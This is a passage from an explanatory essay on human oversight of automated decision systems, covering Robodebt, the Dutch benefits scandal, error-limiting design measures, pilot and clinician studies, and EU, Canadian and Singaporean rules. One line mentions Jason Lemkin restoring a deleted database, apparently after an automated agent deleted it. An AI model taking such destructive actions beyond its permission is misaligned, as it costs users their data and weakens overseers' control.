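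Correcting individual errors could help keep the rule that caused them in use. When one recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero. Her case ended without a ruling on averaging, and the scheme continued until another recipient, Deanna Amato, sued.

Admitting the error also became more expensive over time, because Robodebt collected an average of about A$14 million a month, all of which the government would have to return. The growing bill may have made officials less willing to look closely at the law, even as the case for stopping got stronger.

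### Was automation to blame?

One objection is that people caused both scandals. Australian officials chose a method that their own lawyers had questioned, and a clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debts. The software worked as its designers intended, and a more accurate program wouldn't have helped because the fault was in the policy.

The objection is even stronger for the Dutch case. The tax authority did use a computer model to score applications for risk, and the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. But the model selected applications for staff to examine, and the all-or-nothing rule didn't come from it. In the 2014 cases, a team of investigators picked out the childminding agency. It is hard to tell how many families would have escaped without the model.

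The policy behind Robodebt made its debts unlawful, but a rough estimate suggests that automation accounts for most of them. If staff had applied the same unlawful method at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, they would have completed about 88,000 over the life of the scheme. The government claimed money from 433,000 people, about five times as many. Staff who had to contact employers might also have noticed that the averages were wrong.

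Misplaced trust in a computer can also be part of a management failure. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch operators because faulty accounting software showed money missing. They quote a researcher who blames management rather than technology. The managers did fail, but their mistake was to believe the software over hundreds of people, and the law made this easier. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and branch operators had little access to the system that could have provided that evidence.

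Automation did make one part of the repair easier. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could use its records to find most of the affected debts and refund people without making each of them appeal, which it could also have done in 2017.

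## Which changes reduce the harm that automated errors do?

Designers can prepare to reverse errors before a system makes any, for example by keeping good records, which made Robodebt's refunds easier. They can also cap the damage an error does, give people less to check, or give them more time to check it.

### Making errors cheaper

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It lets people undo the damage from an error, as Jason Lemkin did when he restored his deleted database, but it doesn't help them notice the error.

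How much data a rollback recovers depends on how often a company backs up its data and how long it keeps each backup. If it backs up every 24 hours, a deletion destroys 12 hours of work on average, compared with 30 minutes if it backs up hourly. Fully undoing a slow error requires a backup from before the error began. If a program has been corrupting records for 40 days and the company keeps backups for 30, every backup contains corrupted records. Restoring an old backup also discards all the correct work done since then, and it can't reverse actions such as sending an e-mail or launching a missile.

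Companies can also limit what a system may spend or do. The limit has to cover the total as well as each action, because a program that may refund up to $500 at a time can still pay out $500,000 in 1,000 refunds. It also has to block actions that exceed it, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which nothing enforced. A limit will stop some legitimate actions too. If one genuine refund in 200 exceeds the limit and the program handles 1,000 a day, staff have to approve only about five a day by hand.

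A staged release limits the harm from errors by starting a new system on a small share of cases. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions a day and a new version gets one in 1,000 wrong. A full release would harm about 100 people a day, while a release to 1 percent of cases would harm about one. After three days at 1 percent, the new version would have made 3,000 decisions, and the chance that at least one was wrong is 95 percent. Stopping then would limit the harm to about three people instead of 300. But somebody has to recognise the error. Robodebt's false debts looked like real ones, so a small release would have exposed the fault only if staff had checked some debts against payslips. A staged release also delays any improvements in the new version.

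These limits can define what a program may do without human approval. In Ghanem's rules, a program may block a suspicious connection for a limited time, so a block caused by a false alarm ends even if nobody notices the mistake. He cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which autonomous programs found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, as well as 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. This result is a good reason to let programs search for flaws on their own, but a weaker reason to let them change live systems on their own, because a mistake in the competition couldn't take down a hospital.

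The evidence for all these measures comes more from arithmetic and past incidents than from experiments. Experimental evidence matters less here than it would for training or warnings, because an enforced spending limit works even when people check carelessly.

### Giving people less to check

An office can send only some cases to a person. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades.

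The workshops explored the experiences of four groups of three people, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors. But there is a good argument for checking borderline grades. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the AI's marks are wrong by at most three points. Only students whom the AI gives 47 to 52 can be wrongly passed or failed, so a teacher who regrades those tests correctly will fix all of these errors. The other students may still get slightly wrong marks, but these do much less harm.

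A selection rule like this misses errors it wasn't designed for. If the AI overlooks a page and gives a student 20 points instead of 80, nobody will regrade the test. The office therefore also needs to check a random sample. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), recommends adding random people to those an algorithm has selected for review. Assessors then can't assume that everyone they review is suspicious. The drawback is that some people are investigated purely by chance.

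Software can also rank its alerts by severity. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose prescribing software warned about dangerous drug combinations. Only one hospital ranked the warnings, and doctors there accepted 29 percent of the moderately severe ones, compared with 10 percent at the other. They also accepted all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34 percent, but the ranked system didn't let them override those, so the 100 percent doesn't measure their judgement. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

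### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Designers can also make people think harder about each case instead of reducing the number of cases. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who had to replace one ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. An AI recommended replacements, some of which were wrong.

Two versions of the program showed the AI's recommendation with extra information to help people judge it. Three others were designed to make people think first. One showed the recommendation only after people had given their own answer, one showed it after a delay, and one showed it only if they asked. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these three versions than with the first two.

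People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced this over-reliance the most. That could matter a lot at work, where staff find ways around tools they dislike, such as by typing any answer just to see the AI's. The three versions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The experiment used a low-stakes task, so it can't show how a doctor or a benefits officer would respond after a year of using such a tool.

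An explanation from the AI is easier to add but doesn't reliably help. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. The clinicians chose less accurately when the AI was wrong and gave a limited but easily understood explanation.

Judging first also takes longer. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 percent of errors by spending two minutes checking the machine's answer, or 60 percent by spending five minutes judging independently. If 1 percent of cases are wrong, in 100 hours the reviewer can check 3,000 cases quickly and catch nine errors, or judge 1,200 independently and catch about seven. With these invented numbers, an office would do better to save independent judgement for its most serious cases.

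AP suggests a version that takes less work, in which an assessor decides several cases before the algorithm does and the organisation compares the answers. This doesn't protect the people in the other cases, but it can show whether assessors are still free to reach their own conclusions.

### Typing a route or pressing "accept"

People might also notice more errors if they have to do part of the work themselves. Researchers tested this in the cockpit. Air traffic controllers often change an aircraft's route during a flight, and the pilot traditionally hears the new route by radio, reads it back and types it into the flight computer. A digital link can send the route straight to the computer, and the pilot only has to press a button to accept it. The worry was that a pilot who just presses a button won't think about where the route leads.

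Chandra (1989), in *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, compared three methods of giving pilots a route, using six airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots either heard the route, read it back and typed it in; read it as text and typed it in; or saw it on a map and only had to accept it. The experiment included 60 routes that a pilot should have refused. Automation and the lack of a readback saved a significant amount of time, but pilots may have missed more bad routes as a result.

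But there were too few bad routes to be sure, and each method differed from the others in several ways, so if pilots did worse with the third method, nobody could tell whether the cause was the map, the missing readback or the missing typing.

In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) separated these factors and got the opposite result for typing. During a simulated descent, airline pilots received new routes, some of which led into a storm, to the wrong airport or along an illogical path. The pilots caught more of these errors when the computer entered the route than when they typed it themselves. They also caught more when the route came as a map rather than as text or voice. Reading the route back seemed to help, but the sample was too small to be sure.

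Hahn and Hansman first expected pilots to catch more errors the more times they reviewed a route, but during the experiment they came to believe that the kind of review mattered more. They suggest that automatic entry freed pilots to think about what the new route meant for the flight. This makes sense because a pilot who is typing checks letters and numbers, which can all be correct on a route that leads into a storm.

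It isn't clear how much extra time typing takes with newer equipment. In *Human factors investigation of manual and loadable data comm messages in NextGen*, Letsu-Dake, Ball and Pepitone (2013) tested five crews with the flight computer of a Boeing 777. The crews took 36.7 seconds to respond on average. There was no statistically significant difference between typing a route and loading it automatically, but five crews are too few to rule out a real difference.

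A manual step would be better if it made people look for the error that matters, for example by asking the pilot how close the new route comes to the nearest storm. These studies don't support adding manual work for its own sake.

### Giving people more time

If a system hands over a case before making a decision, a person has more time to act than if it warns them about a decision already under way. In an example from the EDPS, a benefits system that finds a conflict between someone's income records and what they declared should alert an official and, if necessary, transfer the case. This works only if the system can recognise an unusual case and has a way to stop, and designers often wrongly assume that it will do both.

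A veto period gives a person a fixed time to object before the system acts. If a clerk typically takes ten minutes to review a payment, and response times have the same spread as in earlier examples, 5 percent of reviews will miss a 23-minute deadline and 1 percent will miss a 32-minute one. A clerk who is at lunch will miss both. The longer period delays every correct payment by 32 minutes. If a delay does little harm and a wrong payment does a lot, the system should wait for approval instead of treating silence as consent.

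An enforced delay or block slows people down even when they are sure they are right. In a 2010 trial with 1,981 clinicians, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a warning that made it very difficult to prescribe a particular antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians dropped the second drug in 57 percent of cases with the block and 14 percent without it. But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed the combination immediately despite the bleeding risk, so the researchers ended the trial early.

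The five-second trading pause in 2010 had a big advantage over this block because it ended by itself. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that interventions should usually be temporary. If small children walk past while a car is parking itself, the driver should be able to pause it until they have gone. The driver could also take over the steering for a moment, or make the car keep further from a tree this once. The car then carries on as usual, so nobody has to remember to switch anything back.

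Herrmann presents a design idea and some examples but no experiment. The idea addresses the problem at Knight Capital, where staff looked for a repair while the losses grew. People will stop a machine on weaker evidence if stopping it causes little disruption. But some machines can't pause safely, such as an aircraft in flight.

### When nobody has time to step in

Some errors leave people too little time to step in, so only another automatic system can limit the harm, as with the fighters that pull up by themselves. Better statistics are available for cars. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared crash rates for cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle in front 27 percent less often than cars with neither, and cars with both did so 50 percent less often.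 These systems mostly correct drivers' mistakes rather than a computer's, but the comparison shows how much automatic action can help when a person has only a second or two to react.

Where automatic protection isn't possible, an organisation can decide not to automate. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on AI in banking and government, argues that people should use a predictive tool only if they can show that it takes the right things into account in the right way. Human supervision can't make up for a tool that fails this test.

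The chapter's main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. The company that sells COMPAS keeps its workings secret. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because the score wasn't the deciding factor and judges could disagree with it. The chapter's objection is that a judge who doesn't know the reasons for a score can't know how much weight to give it. That seems right, since a judge could avoid this problem by ignoring the score, but then there would be no reason to buy it.

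A person who sees one case at a time may also be unable to detect the fault. Researchers developed formulas for warfarin doses mostly from studies in which over 95 percent of patients had white European ancestry. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions*, these formulas recommend doses that are too low for Black patients, which raises their risk of a stroke. A doctor who carefully checks one recommendation may notice nothing wrong, but someone who compares results across thousands of patients could find the pattern.

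Refusing to automate can also cause harm, because people make bad predictions too. The same chapter describes a 1943 study of 162 college students, in which a formula with only two inputs predicted their grades slightly better than counsellors who had interviewed them. Before rejecting a tool, an organisation should therefore compare its decisions with those of the people who would otherwise decide, rather than with perfect decisions.

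### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight must be stronger when the system is riskier or acts more autonomously. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

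These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In Skitka's study, students who learned about automation bias became better at resisting the aid's wrong instructions but no better at noticing problems it had missed. A stop button doesn't help with problems like these unless the person notices them some other way.

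Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but under some of them the person can still demand that a human reconsider the decision.

This creates an incentive to put a person in the process just to escape the rule. European guidelines therefore do not count a token gesture as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The AP's draft adds tests such as how many cases assessors handle a day, how long they have for each and whether they can overrule the algorithm without punishment. The draft sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount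 depends on the decision.

Canada's directive ties human involvement to a system's impact level. In its 2023 wording, systems at Levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, while a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This puts human effort where the stakes are supposed to be highest, but flaws in the score can misdirect that effort. If the deduction for good precautions moves a system from Level III to Level II, a person no longer has to make the final decision.

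Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents. The framework advises them to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and check regularly whether that approval works.

| | Stakes | Workload | Time |
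|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems only, with oversight matched to the risk | No limit on cases per person | A way to stop the system, but no minimum time for review |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Only in guidance, such as the Dutch draft | Only in guidance |
| Canada's directive, 2023 wording | A person decides at Levels III and IV | No limit on cases per person | No minimum time for review |
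| Singapore's framework | Approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Approval only at chosen points | No minimum time for review |

All four address the stakes of a decision far better than they address the reviewer's workload or time. An insurer's doctor who approves a denial every 1.2 seconds might satisfy a rule that only requires a person to make the final decision. A single minimum review time would be a bad rule, because some decisions take seconds and others take days. Regulators could instead require organisations to report how many cases each reviewer handles, how long the reviewer spends on each and what share of planted errors the reviewer catches.

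### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that they share two flaws. Research on automation bias suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who checks them. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame rather than the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

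Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to let the public review that justification. An agency that relies on human oversight would have to give evidence that its reviewers catch errors, which agencies usually assume.

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism in its guidance. It argues that human oversight cannot serve as a safety net for defective systems, and warns that relying on people can lead organisations to neglect testing. From 2014 to 2019, for example, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, each of which received different help. Advisers could officially change the result, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

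The guidance still supports oversight that meets four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to overrule the system and a real intention to protect the people affected. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. In an experiment cited in the guidance, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending showed no preference for a fair AI's recommendations over an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

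A better defence of human review is that people know things an algorithm doesn't. AP gives the example of an algorithm flagging a warehouse worker for arriving late, when a supervisor can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. An algorithm may also treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is secret for their protection. Human review can correct unusual cases like these even if it rarely catches a faulty rule that affects everyone. Green's criticism is strongest when an agency uses such corrections as evidence that human review can also catch faulty rules.

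In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a wrong report about one patient, a developer looks for a decline in the AI's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the AI. They also warn that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

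Under one definition, oversight is measured by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a stricter test than whether a person was present. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of those errors but also overturn 1 percent of the 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 60 old errors and adds 99 new ones, so oversight has increased the total from 100 to 159, although an agency that counted only the 40 corrections would call the programme a success.

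The framework is a proposal, and its layers could fail just as a single reviewer can if nobody has the time or authority to act. In Australia, government lawyers and a tribunal both found the fault in Robodebt, but neither could stop the scheme. Outside pressure may be necessary. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (September 2026), called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A regulator could refuse a system that has no evidence that its oversight works, as Green proposes, but only if the law gives it that power before the system is in use.
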